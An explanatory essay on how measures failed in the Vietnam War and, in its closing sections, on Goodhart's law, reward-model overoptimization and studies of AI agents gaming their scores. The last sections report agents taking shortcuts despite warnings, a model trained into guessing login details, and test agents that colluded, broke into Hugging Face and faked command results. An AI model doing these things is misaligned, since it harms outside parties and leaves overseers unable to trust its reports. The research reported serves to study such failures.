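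The estimates also apply only to places where the grade affected the decision to bomb. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the study cannot show whether those strikes worked. It is mainly evidence about bombing when planners had little information.

Dell and Querubin also compared 302 hamlets near the boundary between two military regions, a comparison that did not depend on the thresholds. Marines commanded the northernmost region and placed small units in villages, while the Army commanded the next region south and relied more on firepower. Hamlets on the Marines' side had fewer Viet Cong attacks and better access to schools and health care, though the Viet Cong's political organisation was about equally common on both sides. This fits the bombing results, but it is weaker evidence because the Army and the Marines differed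 in other ways, such as how they rotated officers.

### How far anyone could trust the grades

In the second half of 1967, Pool and colleagues at the Simulmatics Corporation, a research firm, visited 40 districts to test the original letter grades. In 28 of them, Vietnamese students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned these interviews into grades and compared them with the grades the advisers had given. The comparison could show whether different observers agreed, which is easier to establish than whether any of them was right.

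The advisers' security grades had a correlation of 0.53 with both the hamlet chiefs' answers and the researchers' own ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For development, which covered matters such as schools and welfare, the correlations were 0.30 with the chiefs and 0.14 with the researchers. The overall correlation with ordinary villagers was 0.07. Pool and colleagues report that 69 percent of the advisers' grades were within one letter of the villagers', but chance alone would have produced 67 percent.

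They still judged the security grades highly reliable. They argued that the comparison ratings also contained errors, so the advisers might have been closer to the truth than the correlations suggest. That is reasonable, but with a correlation of 0.53, a grade could still easily be wrong about a particular hamlet. They accepted this, and concluded that the system was sound for following trends in a district or the whole country but not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. Averaging 50 hamlets partly cancels random errors, but a planner choosing one hamlet to bomb relies on a single grade with its full error.

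The same report nevertheless suggested that advisers could use the grades to identify priority areas for military operations.

Information was also poorest in the most dangerous places. Of the 11 advisers who thought security in their district was low, seven visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets, compared with six of the other 28. For their own safety, the interviewers never went to hamlets graded E or to those under Viet Cong control. The researchers therefore had no check on the lowest grades, which were later associated with the most bombing.

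Other differences between advisers mattered too. The average grade in a district matched the researchers' rating in 14 of 16 districts where the adviser spoke some Vietnamese, but in only 6 of 12 where he spoke none. It matched in all nine districts with a civilian adviser and in 11 of the other 19. The samples are small, and better-staffed districts may have been easier to grade.

Pool and colleagues found little sign that advisers were under pressure to report progress. Two of the 40 said their South Vietnamese counterparts had pressed them, without success, over particular grades, and one said his own superior's likely reaction had affected his ratings. Grades did not rise steadily during an adviser's tour. The interviews were anonymous, but an officer might still hesitate to admit inflating his reports. The advisers were more optimistic than the researchers by over a letter grade in 7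 of the 28 districts, and more pessimistic by that much in only one. The researchers also warned that superiors might start judging advisers by their grades as the system became more important.

David Donovan, who saw advisers collect the data during his tour, later wrote that they were overworked, left the job to subordinates and raised their answers over time to fake progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was probably common but doubt that his experience was typical, because scores tended to fall during the years they studied. Advisers could still have inflated the scores, since real conditions might have worsened faster than the scores fell, but the decline makes it less likely that they could simply report success every month.

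*Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) notes that the system was already very controversial during the war. Yet researchers have found the records valuable. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* uses them to show that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled. Robert Komer, who had directed the pacification programme, wrote in 1970 that the data's "full exploitation may have to be left to the academic community". Researchers can tolerate many individual errors if they have thousands of hamlets and time to check other sources. They can also use the separate answers, which planners did not receive with the grade.

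### The trouble with a single grade

A planner who saw that a hamlet had dropped from B to C could not tell why. Guerrillas might have moved in, or several less important answers might have changed. Schools and clinics counted a little towards the score, so in a hamlet close to a threshold, the loss of a school could in principle have lowered the grade and made bombing more likely. The meaning of a grade could also change when nothing in the hamlet had, because between 1970 and 1971 officials changed how the computer combined the submodels so that economic questions counted for less.

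The grade also didn't show how uncertain the rating was. Suppose the answers for one submodel make a hamlet equally likely to be an A or an E. Its expected score is (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3, a C, the same as a hamlet that is certainly a C. It would make sense to send someone to find out more about the first hamlet, but a planner who sees only the grades can't tell the two apart.

Planners treated a low security grade as a reason to bomb a hamlet, but bombing tended to make security worse. The next quarter's answers recorded the decline, the grade fell, and the hamlet became more likely to be hit again. Printing the decimals would have shown planners that some B and C hamlets were almost the same, but bombing them would still have been a mistake. Rounding the scores gave these similar hamlets different grades, which made the damage measurable decades later.

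This could happen even if every adviser was honest, unlike the killings that the body count encouraged, which depended on people trying to improve a number. A more accurate grade might have registered the decline sooner and so hastened the next strike. Officials had designed the system to describe the state of the villages, so its tests checked whether the description was right. To find out whether it was a good guide for bombing, they would have had to follow similar hamlets with and without strikes, as Dell and Querubin did more than forty years later.

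For a hamlet just below a rounding threshold, part of the reason it was bombed could be that a computer had rounded its score down, for example from 4.49 to 4. An American leaflet from earlier in the war gave villagers a simpler explanation: "Your village was bombed because you gave food to the Viet Cong."

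## How unfavourable findings travelled up the chain of command

For most of the war, senior American leaders knew that their favourable figures were in doubt. Daddis quotes a White House meeting of December 1965 at which Johnson asked McNamara whether there was "no sure victory", whatever the military did. "That's right," McNamara said. "We have been too optimistic." Over the next few years, analysts at the Pentagon and the CIA collected evidence against the attrition strategy and the official estimate of enemy strength, and much of it reached the people in charge. Some officials kept this evidence out of the published figures, and others read it but preferred a more hopeful interpretation. National averages also unintentionally hid some bad news.

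### The systems analysis office

Alain Enthoven, an economist who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office for McNamara. *Too Little McNamara?*, Barrett's book review for Time, describes the office's basic job as estimating what forces and weapons a mission required and what they would cost. Enthoven explained the method in a mid-1980s American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*. Analysts plot spending on missiles against the number of targets the missiles could destroy. The curve eventually flattens because the missiles already cover everything worth hitting, and further money is better spent elsewhere.

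The method needs an agreed measure of results, such as targets destroyed. In Vietnam, nobody had settled what that measure should be.

From January 1967 the office published its studies of the war in a regular bulletin, the Southeast Asia Analysis Report. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints all fifty issues. About 350 copies of each issue went to readers in the Pentagon, the Saigon headquarters, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. A notice on the first page stated that the bulletin was unofficial and might not reflect the views of the Secretary of Defense. The analysts invited rebuttals and printed them.

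In a November 1968 survey, 52 of 55 recipients called the bulletin useful. One headquarters replied that the bulletin met no essential need but asked to keep receiving seven copies. Other critics complained that it left "distorted impressions" and that its wide circulation implied the Secretary of Defense had accepted its conclusions.

### Who started the fighting

In May 1967 the office published a study of 56 fights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon (a few dozen soldiers). The analysts used detailed accounts that S. L. A. Marshall and F. J. West had compiled with the armed services' support. The enemy had ambushed or assaulted American troops in 37 of the fights (66 percent). In seven more, advancing Americans ran into a hidden enemy who was ready for them, so the enemy had the advantage of surprise in 44 fights (79 percent). In another three, the American commander knew what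 he was facing, but the enemy still chose to stand and fight. The enemy had therefore willingly accepted 47 of the fights (84 percent).

The analysts also read commanders' reports on 77 operations from the first ten months of 1966 to find out what share of enemy losses came from fights the enemy had sought. They could tell who had sought contact for only 3,215 of the 9,458 enemy soldiers killed or captured. Of those 3,215, 62 percent were lost in fights the enemy had sought. The reports were too vague to classify the other two-thirds of the losses, so the true share could have been anywhere from 21 to 87 percent.

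A May 1969 study had better data on losses. It covered 68 fights between October 1966 and May 1968 that Army historians had described in detail.

| How the fight began | Fights | Enemy dead | American dead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enemy assaulted an American defensive position | 22 | 1,922 | 168 |
| Enemy ambushed a moving American unit | 8 | 532 | 162 |
| Enemy attacked troops as they landed by helicopter | 2 | 137 | 21 |
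| Americans advanced into a hidden enemy position | 14 | 572 | 53 |
| Americans attacked a position they knew about | 15 | 891 | 72 |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Both sides were surprised | 2 | 11 | 4 |

The analysts classed the first four rows as fights the enemy had started or chosen to accept. Those rows account for 68 percent of the fights, 77 percent of the enemy dead and 84 percent of the American dead. The fourth row is debatable, because a hidden unit may not always have been able to slip away. Even without that row, 63 percent of enemy losses came in attacks the enemy could have chosen not to make.

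McNamara later conceded that the enemy largely controlled its own casualties. Suppose the enemy loses 10,000 soldiers in a month and can replace 7,000, so it seems to have passed Westmoreland's crossover point. If 63 percent of those losses come from its own attacks, it can halve the attacks and lose about 3,150 fewer soldiers. Its losses then fall to 6,850, which it can replace. The Americans would have learned almost nothing from the first month's losses about whether they could inflict as many again.

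Commanders could hardly have told from the kill ratio alone whether the enemy was choosing his own losses. He was doing so when he assaulted a defended position, and he lost 11 men for every American killed. When the Americans attacked a position they knew about, he lost 12.

The sample favoured large battles, with an average of 7.1 American deaths per fight compared with 2.2 for all contacts in the region around Saigon, so the exact percentages may not apply to the whole war. But the office had also studied 165 engagements in December 1967 and found that the enemy started 73 percent of them, and an Army study of earlier battles found 88 percent. Although the studies covered different battles and used somewhat different definitions, they all found that the enemy usually started the fight.

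The analysts accepted that the enemy could not stay hidden forever, because he had to protect his political organisation in the South and keep inflicting casualties if he wanted the Americans to leave. This set some lower limit on his losses, though he could still decide when and how often to fight.

By January 1970 the office thought American forces had gained moderate control over both sides' deaths after the enemy's costly offensives of 1968. It thought the enemy had almost lost the ability to drive up American deaths but still had a high degree of control over how many of its own troops died.

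### The Army's objections

In September 1968 the analysts had tried another method, comparing deaths with military activity in each month from January 1966 to June 1968. The number of enemy attacks had a correlation of 0.91 with enemy deaths and 0.93 with American deaths. Neither death count correlated much with the number of large operations by American and South Vietnamese forces. The analysts concluded that the enemy held the initiative.

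In a rebuttal that the office printed in October, the Army Staff pointed out that a large operation might include a dozen fights but appear only once in the data, while every enemy attack appeared separately. Deaths would therefore tend to follow the number of enemy attacks more closely, whoever held the initiative. This was a good objection. When the analysts instead counted the days that battalions spent on operations, they found a moderate relationship with deaths.

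The Army Staff also argued that a force that used its initiative mainly to avoid combat was not dominating the battlefield. The analysts replied that this would be true in a war like Korea, but in a long guerrilla war the enemy needed only to keep his losses low enough to outlast the Americans. Their reply defended their view of the strategy but did not fix the flaw in their comparison of operations with attacks, so the studies of individual fights are better evidence.

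The correlation between enemy attacks and American deaths also varied by region. It was only 0.16 in II Corps, the military region that included the Central Highlands, but about 0.85 in the regions to its north and south. The analysts reported the difference and suggested that neither side had the initiative in II Corps. But an official who cited only the national correlation in a briefing would have described a pattern that did not hold in one of the country's four military regions.

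### What the President heard

McNamara doubted attrition independently of these studies. In *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, McNamara (1966) told Johnson that even many more than 470,000 American troops would not kill enough of the enemy to break their morale as long as they thought they could outlast the Americans. The United States had 325,000 troops in Vietnam at the time.

In spring 1967, Westmoreland told Johnson that the war could go on for five years unless the Viet Cong's organisation fell apart. He said it could last three years with 565,000 troops, or two with 665,000. This account of their meeting comes from *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, part of the secret history that McNamara commissioned that June.

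These numbers were sobering, but they were based on the assumption that more American troops would shorten the war. If the enemy controlled most of his losses, he could respond to the extra troops by fighting less. The general and the Secretary of Defense gave Johnson different advice, but both warned him. The general, who wanted more troops, told him that the war would be long, and the Secretary told him that more troops would not break the enemy.

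### Whether systems analysis lost the war

Many soldiers later blamed the Pentagon's analysts for the defeat. A soldier's essay in Wilson Quarterly repeats a joke in which officials feed a computer a mass of figures, ask when the United States will win, and get the answer "You won in 1964!"

Enthoven and his former aide K. Wayne Smith replied in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* that hardly anyone had applied systems analysis to the way the war was fought. They wrote that nobody had "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war". As Barrett summarises their case, the office's technical role kept it out of the main decisions, and the Joint Chiefs dismissed its informal studies. Its pilot studies showed that the enemy had enough manpower to fight on for years even if the inflated body counts were correct, but these studies came after Washington had committed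 itself to the war.

Enthoven and Smith had an obvious interest in this version, but other records support much of it. Two 1966 entries in the chronology of *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a* show Enthoven dealing with changes to the Army's deployment plans and a bookkeeping matter. The office's bulletin began almost two years after American combat troops landed. Enthoven told *American Heritage* that Westmoreland did not think he needed scientific analysis of which operations worked, and compared him to surgeons who fear that a careful evaluation might show that their operations don't work.

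In September 1968, however, the office's own civilian analysts judged South Vietnamese forces by how many of the enemy they killed. They calculated that it would have taken another 106 American battalions to match the improvement in those forces' killing rate. The Army Staff objected that the number of enemy killed was "not a true measure" of the forces' effectiveness, because units had different missions and the figure left out leadership, morale and training.

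The charge is mostly wrong about the office but partly right about the Pentagon. McNamara's demand for figures encouraged everyone to count, but nobody insisted on comparing the results of different operations and stopping those that failed. Barrett asks why McNamara, who had authority over both the analysts and the generals, never made them do this, and finds no satisfactory answer in the book.

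### The dispute over enemy strength

The attrition strategy also needed a reliable estimate of the enemy's size. In May 1967 Westmoreland's headquarters counted 292,000 enemies in South Vietnam, while the CIA thought there were probably about 500,000. Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, describes the disagreement in a history of the agency's Vietnam estimates published by the CIA.

The CIA and military headquarters broadly agreed on the number of regular enemy soldiers but disagreed about the part-time forces, which included village guerrillas, self-defence militias and youth groups that carried supplies and laid mines and traps. Headquarters put these irregulars at 112,760 and left the figure unchanged for more than eighteen months. George Allen, a CIA analyst who had helped produce the original estimate in 1962, called it a guess. Sam Adams, a younger colleague, had found a captured document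 that put the number of guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province alone at 50,000. By December 1966 he thought the enemy's total strength was 600,000.

Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted one agreed figure of enemy strength for a national intelligence estimate, a formal paper for the President and his advisers. In September 1967 he sent a team to Saigon under George Carver, his special assistant for Vietnam. Carver cabled back that officers at the military headquarters there were "stonewalling, obviously under orders", and that he could only conclude they had been told not to go above 300,000. Komer, the pacification chief, told him that counting the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

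After three days Carver gave way. The two sides agreed on a total of 249,000, listed 85,000 political workers separately, and gave no number for the militias and similar groups. The final estimate in November was even lower.

| Estimate | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|
| National estimate, July 1966 | 285,000–305,000 |
| Westmoreland's headquarters, May 1967 | 292,000 |
| CIA, May 1967 | About 500,000, perhaps more |
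| Saigon agreement, September 1967 | 249,000, plus 85,000 political workers |
| National estimate, November 1967 | 188,000–208,000 |

The top of the range fell by almost 100,000 between the two national estimates, and much of the drop came from the choice of which groups to count. The later estimate explained that its categories had changed, and deep in the text it said that the enemy's full strength was "of course considerably greater". But the summary at the front gave numbers only for regulars and guerrillas, so any total based on it left out the other groups.

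Leaving out the militias also distorted the attrition calculations. If American troops killed a militiaman, he could appear in the body count even though the official estimate of enemy strength had never included him. Adams had noticed a similar discrepancy. He estimated that the enemy was losing about a quarter of a million people a year to casualties and desertion, out of an official force of about 280,000, and wondered who the Americans were still fighting.

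### The argument over motive

In 1975 Adams accused American military intelligence of deliberately underestimating the enemy. CBS broadcast a similar charge, and Westmoreland sued. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that the 1984–85 trial released a huge amount of information about the dispute. Westmoreland dropped the case before the jury reached a verdict.

The CIA and the military headquarters genuinely disagreed about whom to count. A CIA paper on the dispute says that the agency had always accepted the headquarters' list of combat troops, support troops and armed guerrillas as a reasonable measure of the combat threat. But the CIA wanted to count the whole insurgency, including militias and political workers. Officers in Saigon argued that the militias had little military value and that nobody had good data on them. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts, agreed that the evidence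 for the higher figure was "spongy".

Carver later defended the compromise by arguing that the enemy could not keep up the Tet Offensive, the nationwide attack of early 1968, and so must have been weaker than the CIA had thought. This is a poor argument, since a large force could also have stopped because of heavy losses.

Officials should not have fixed the total in advance, even if the militias did not belong in it. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the headquarters' count, told Allen in July 1967 that he personally accepted the figure of 500,000 but that "our hands are tied". Hawkins and his former superior, General Joseph McChristian, later gave similar testimony. Their memories may have shifted by then, but cables from 1967 support their accounts. In August 1967, General Abrams, then Westmoreland's deputy, warned that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters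 would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher number.

Officials therefore hid the larger estimate from the public, but not from the White House. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate. The day after the November estimate came out, Helms told Johnson that he had considered not publishing it. A week later Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy could see his own strength "steadily declining".

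The CIA also discounted a warning from its own Saigon station. On 8 December 1967 the station reported that captured documents called for coordinated attacks throughout South Vietnam, and that the coming offensive would probably decide the direction of the war. Carver passed the report to Rostow a week later, adding in a note that it did not represent the agency's considered view and rested on questionable assumptions. In September he had complained that officers in Saigon would not consider his own evidence. The Tet Offensive began less than seven weeks after his note.

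### Claims from Lam Son 719

In February 1971 South Vietnamese troops invaded Laos to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, in an operation called Lam Son 719. American planes and helicopters supported them, but American ground troops stopped at the border. The North Vietnamese were expecting the attack. By early March they outnumbered the South Vietnamese two to one, and later that month they drove them out of Laos. South Vietnam reported almost 7,400 casualties and lost about half of the tanks, artillery and armoured carriers it had sent.

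South Vietnam's Joint General Staff nevertheless told President Nguyen Van Thieu that the operation had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of enemy ammunition. Americans estimated that a total of 160,000 tons of supplies had entered Laos from North Vietnam during the last three dry-season campaigns. The staff credited half the destruction to B-52 bombers, though ground troops had inspected only a small share of the bombed sites.

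American headquarters cut the claim to about 20,000 tons. The lower figure was still equal to a third of the supplies that had entered Laos in the whole 1970–71 season, though some of the ammunition could have come from older stocks. Even so, an official in Washington who saw only that figure would not have known how unreliable the reports behind it were.

The count of more than 13,600 enemy dead had a similar problem. If two soldiers were wounded for each one killed, the enemy would have suffered about 40,000 casualties, more than its entire force in the battle. At South Vietnam's own ratio of more than three wounded for each death, the total would be higher still. Yet the enemy's heaviest attacks came in the last days of the battle.

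American intelligence officers also thought that the South Vietnamese had exaggerated the number of deaths from air strikes in the areas their troops searched. They accepted the overall figure of 4,364 because they assumed that unreported deaths would offset the exaggeration. They could not measure either error, so they had no good reason to think the two would cancel out. They could reach this hopeful conclusion without anyone hiding evidence.

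Claims about traffic on the Trail varied just as widely. Headquarters reportedly credited the operation with a 20 percent cut, while President Nixon reportedly spoke of perhaps 75 percent. Someone may have exaggerated on the way up, but the two figures may also have covered different roads or weeks. During the operation the North Vietnamese sent most of their supplies down Route 914, at the western edge of the South Vietnamese advance, where ground troops hardly opposed them. Traffic on the roads nearest the fighting could therefore have fallen steeply while total traffic fell only a little. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which roads and dates each figure covered.

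On 15 March, before the enemy's final offensive, General Clay reported that the full effect of the operation was "yet to be manifested". Air Force analysts expected to see it in the enemy's actions over the following 12 to 18 months. A year later North Vietnam launched its 1972 invasion, with many tanks and guns that the sensors had missed.

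## Why pursuing a measure weakens its link with the goal

Even if every officer in Vietnam had reported honestly and nobody had won promotion with a high count, commanders who chose by the figures would still have been disappointed, because the options with the best figures tend to be the ones whose errors most exaggerate their value. Ordinary random error only makes results smaller than they look. Results can get worse if a few errors are huge, if planners use the measure where nobody has checked it, or if people or machines start trying to raise the measure itself instead of achieving the goal. AI agents tried to raise the measure itself in more than half the runs of one recent test, though that evidence comes from software research, not targeting.

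### Goal plus error

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the simplest case as M = G + E, where M is the measure, G is the goal and E is the error. For a list of possible targets, G would be each target's real military value and M would be the score the planner sees.

Suppose G and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1 percent of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring 1 percent of targets score 2.67 × 1.41, or about 3.8, on average. Because G and E vary equally, only half of that average score, about 1.9, comes from the goal, and the other half is error.

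| Targets chosen | Average score | Average real value | Real value if the planner could see G |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

Being more selective still helps, because the real value rises with every row. But the gap between the score and the real value also grows, so a commander who believes the scores will be more disappointed the more selective he is.

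The share of a high score that reflects the goal G, rather than the error E, is the variance of G divided by the sum of the variances of G and E. If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, that share is 80 percent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, describes this as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes's rule gives the right discount for each score.

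Halving every score corrects the forecast but leaves the targets in the same order. The order changes only if some sources are more reliable than others. Suppose one target scores 3 on a source whose errors have the same variance as the goal, and another scores 2 on a source whose errors have a quarter of that variance. The first is worth 1.5 on average and the second 1.6, so the planner should prefer the second. He needs a record of each source's reliability to know this, and the single letter grade for a Vietnamese hamlet did not include one.

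### A few very large errors

If errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are almost impossible. Real errors can have heavier tails, so extreme ones are rare but not negligible. The best scores may then be a poor guide to the goal.

Suppose a list has 10,000 targets with real values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Software scores 9,990 of them perfectly, but a fault adds 2 to the scores of the other ten, whose real values are typical of the whole list. If a planner picks the 5,000 targets with the highest scores, their average real value is 0.75. The top 1,000 average 0.95, but the top 20 average only 0.75 because half of them have faulty scores. The top ten all have faulty scores and average 0.5, no better than ten targets drawn at random. Yet the correlation between score and real value across the whole list is about 0.98, so most accuracy tests would make the software look excellent.

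*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a more general version. It assumes that the goal lies between 0 and 1 and that errors follow a power law, so extreme errors become rarer only slowly. As the planner picks a smaller share of the options, the average goal value of his picks rises, then falls back towards the average for all the options. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 can do harm if he picks fewer than about half the options. By the same guide, safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

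Heavy tails can also help. If the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, the highest scores become an excellent guide to the goal. A planner facing one vital bridge and a thousand unimportant huts may be right to trust the top of his list. He has to check the highest scores separately to find out which situation he is in, because the overall correlation doesn't show it.

These results assume that errors are independent of real value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. In that case, the average value of the chosen options falls without limit. A milder version of this could happen in targeting, because a crowded market contains many vehicles and phones that software could misread.

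### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which using a measure can break its link with the goal. In the regressional variant, which the first worked example illustrates, selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. Task Force Alpha forwarded only its most promising truck reports, and some must have looked promising by chance.

In the extremal variant, choosing extreme values of a measure leads into conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. An instrument may read wind speed correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it. In Vietnam, interviewers tested the hamlet grades only in the safer hamlets, but planners bombed most often where the grades were lowest.

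In the causal variant, the person in charge acts on the system, and the action itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters the marks raises the results without anyone learning more. Similarly, American officials in 1967 lowered their estimate of enemy strength by leaving out the militias, which did not reduce the enemy's actual strength.

In the adversarial variant, other people act on the measure for their own reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. American soldiers who shot farmers and reported them as guerrillas were likewise producing what their superiors rewarded.

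The variants often occur together, and their definitions don't show how strong each effect is. Measuring that in a war is very difficult, because nobody can fight the same campaign again with a different amount of pressure to raise the count. Researchers can repeat an experiment in software and vary the pressure on the measure.

### Pushing a reward model too far

To train a chatbot, a company asks people to compare pairs of answers, then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers they prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer could optimize for it.

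Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller proxy models. They then pursued high proxy scores in two ways. In best-of-n, a language model wrote n answers and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

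The proxy's score kept climbing with either method, while the true score rose, reached a peak and then fell. Two formulas fitted the true score, R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from what the model would have written before optimisation. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss.

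With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of six answers gives a true score of about 0.75. The score peaks at 1 when keeping the best of about 150, then falls back to 0.75 at 22,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the real curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

Random error of the first kind could not have made the true score fall by itself, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy that learned to favour longer answers might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. The experiment used a model in place of people, so it could not include the gap between what people choose and what they want. Its language models were also too weak to manipulate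 the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with a much larger model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

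If data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, for instance by going from 100 comparisons to 100 million. Optimising harder without more data brings no further benefit and may do harm. The formula describes chatbot answers, but the same reasoning suggests that a headquarters with few verified strikes should be wary of picking only the options with the highest damage scores.

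### How often AI agents exploit their scores

The models of 2022 only wrote answers, while today's agents can also run programs, read files and look for weaknesses in a test. Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers have measured it in several ways.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted optional shortcuts in three data-analysis tasks. In one, the agent had to predict a number for each record from 50 measurements. The records came in groups, as if several came from one device, and the same groups appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could work out how the measurements related to the number or look up each group's usual number. The lookup raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new groups.

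Two AI judges classed 57.1 percent of the seven agents' runs as reward hacking. The rate was 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 percent for GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8 percent, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

An agent told only to raise a score has arguably done its job by taking the shortcut, but agents often took it even when the instructions warned against it. The warning, included in half of the runs, lowered the rate of shortcut-taking only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. The rate fell by 24 points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

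*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 long engineering tasks such as designing an electric aircraft. The agents could try their work on some cases but never saw the others. Every model did worse on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, by 18 points on average, and the models overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. Deliberate cheating made little difference to these results. The researchers gave a zero wherever it had affected the submitted work, but this changed only eight of the 2,912 scores because the other trials with such cheating had already scored zero.

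Most of this gap apparently arose from honest work on the visible cases, though some of the hidden cases may have been harder. Each model made eight attempts at every task. Choosing the attempt with the best visible score achieved only about half the gain of a perfect choice. The first worked example also gave a half, but that figure came from assuming equal variances, so the match is a coincidence, although the cause is similar.

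An agent can also spoil its result by faithfully following a poor measure. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent told to sort items into a hierarchy of categories and raise a coherence score. The agent easily raised the score by creating more and finer categories, but the deepest ones ended up with one item each and the hierarchy was useless. The developers added a limit and another measure, but in 15 further runs the agent never met all three of their criteria for a usable hierarchy, which suggested that the criteria conflicted.

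Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the test. *TasteVal* (2026) found none in the official submissions of four leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and partly credits carefully designed prompts and tasks. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged most runs on one task and none on a mathematics task. When GPT models broke the rules in that benchmark, they usually repeated the same procedure with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result, which is the regressional variant done deliberately. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found across 21 games that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A buyer therefore can't take a low rate on a coding test as evidence about a targeting program.

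For the same reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns against pooling rates from different designs. Comparisons within one design are more useful. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is DeepSeek-V3 trained further with reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. V3 itself had a rate of 0.6 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this pair suggestive, since it covers only one family of models.

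Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a clearer example of training that produced the habit. Some computer-use training exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and the model then showed related behaviour in exercises outside its training. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs, and reports that the model's rate of successful cheating in training is at or near the lowest among its recent models.

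### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent had a computer-security exercise that required it to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. Some exercises were impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared store of software, and about 700 joined the attack.

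METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs why the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. The investigators found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But the agents assumed in their written reasoning that an automatic scorer would also read the record of their actions, to check that they had used the intended flaw. They broke in to look for records of other runs that might reveal how the scorer worked, which seemed to matter more to them than stealing the answers.

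The agents had attacked another company to satisfy a check that OpenAI was not running. The generated flags would have passed.

Agents also faked the recorded result of a command in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, though all the fakes METR noticed were small trials. A reviewer who relied on such a transcript could be checking results the agent had altered.

METR's account of motive has limits. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and used AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential material. Many of the agents also ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, so the incident does not show how often ordinary products would behave this way.

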